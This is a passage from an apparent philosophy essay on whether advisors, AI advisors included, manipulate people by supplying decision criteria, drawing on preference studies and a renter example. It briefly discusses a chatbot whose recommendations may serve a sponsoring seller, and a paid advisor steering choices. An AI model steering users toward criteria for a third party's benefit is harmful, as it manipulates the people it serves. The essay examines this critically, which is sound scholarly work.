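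This explanation fits the results, but the study can't confirm it. Students may instead have tired of the jokes on the posters. Only one student took a humorous poster without analysing their reasons, so the study couldn't test this. Students who gave reasons and still took a painting also seemed less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons, although they had apparently made the usual choice. The drop in satisfaction looked largest among students who had taken few art courses, but that comparison was inconclusive too.

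The students came up with their own reasons, so this is only indirect evidence about criteria supplied by an advisor. An AI advisor might well have a similar effect, since it can only argue from what it can put into words. It can describe the quiet courtyard and the decibel readings, but would find it harder to describe why the renter felt at home in flat A. If she chooses B for the AI's reasons, she may later miss that feeling and be unable to explain what went wrong.

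### Why lasting and fading prove so little

A criterion may last because the person has considered it and agrees with it, but there are other explanations. The participants who kept misreading tissue samples probably hadn't endorsed anything. Habit may explain why the tent shoppers went on favouring the attributes a program had asked about, and why the property experts applied what they had learned in Frankfurt to Chemnitz. People also tend to like something more once they have chosen it, which Wilson and colleagues mention as working against their own result. If the renter moves into flat B and still values quiet a year later, this may be partly because she has signed a lease and wants to feel she chose well.

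An opinion can also last because nobody has questioned it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most readers who had kept their book still wanted it after learning which titles were sponsored. But this disclosure concerned the seller's motive and didn't challenge the reasons the chatbot had given.

Fading acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Cailloux and Meinard count forgetting an argument as a change of perspective, but people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. The renter may agree that quiet matters, then leave it off her list the next time she moves, just as the business students left off criteria they rated highly. If she agrees at once when someone reminds her, she had forgotten the criterion but still accepts it. A criterion may also matter for one decision only. Someone may give a friend's feelings extra weight when deciding about a wedding, then return to her usual priorities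 the following week, without having been manipulated.

Old habits can return for bad reasons too. Suppose a manager realises that he has been ignoring how his decisions affect the night staff, takes this into account for a month and then slips back. His old way of deciding has returned, as the students' taste in posters may have, but that doesn't make it his considered view. Wilson and colleagues make the related point that analysing one's reasons could help change feelings such as racial prejudice.

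An advisor can steer someone towards a criterion she still fully endorses after hearing the counter-arguments and living with her choice for years. If B's landlord had paid the advisor to bring up noise, the advisor would have steered the renter even if she heard and rejected every argument against paying extra for quiet and was still glad of the courtyard ten years later.
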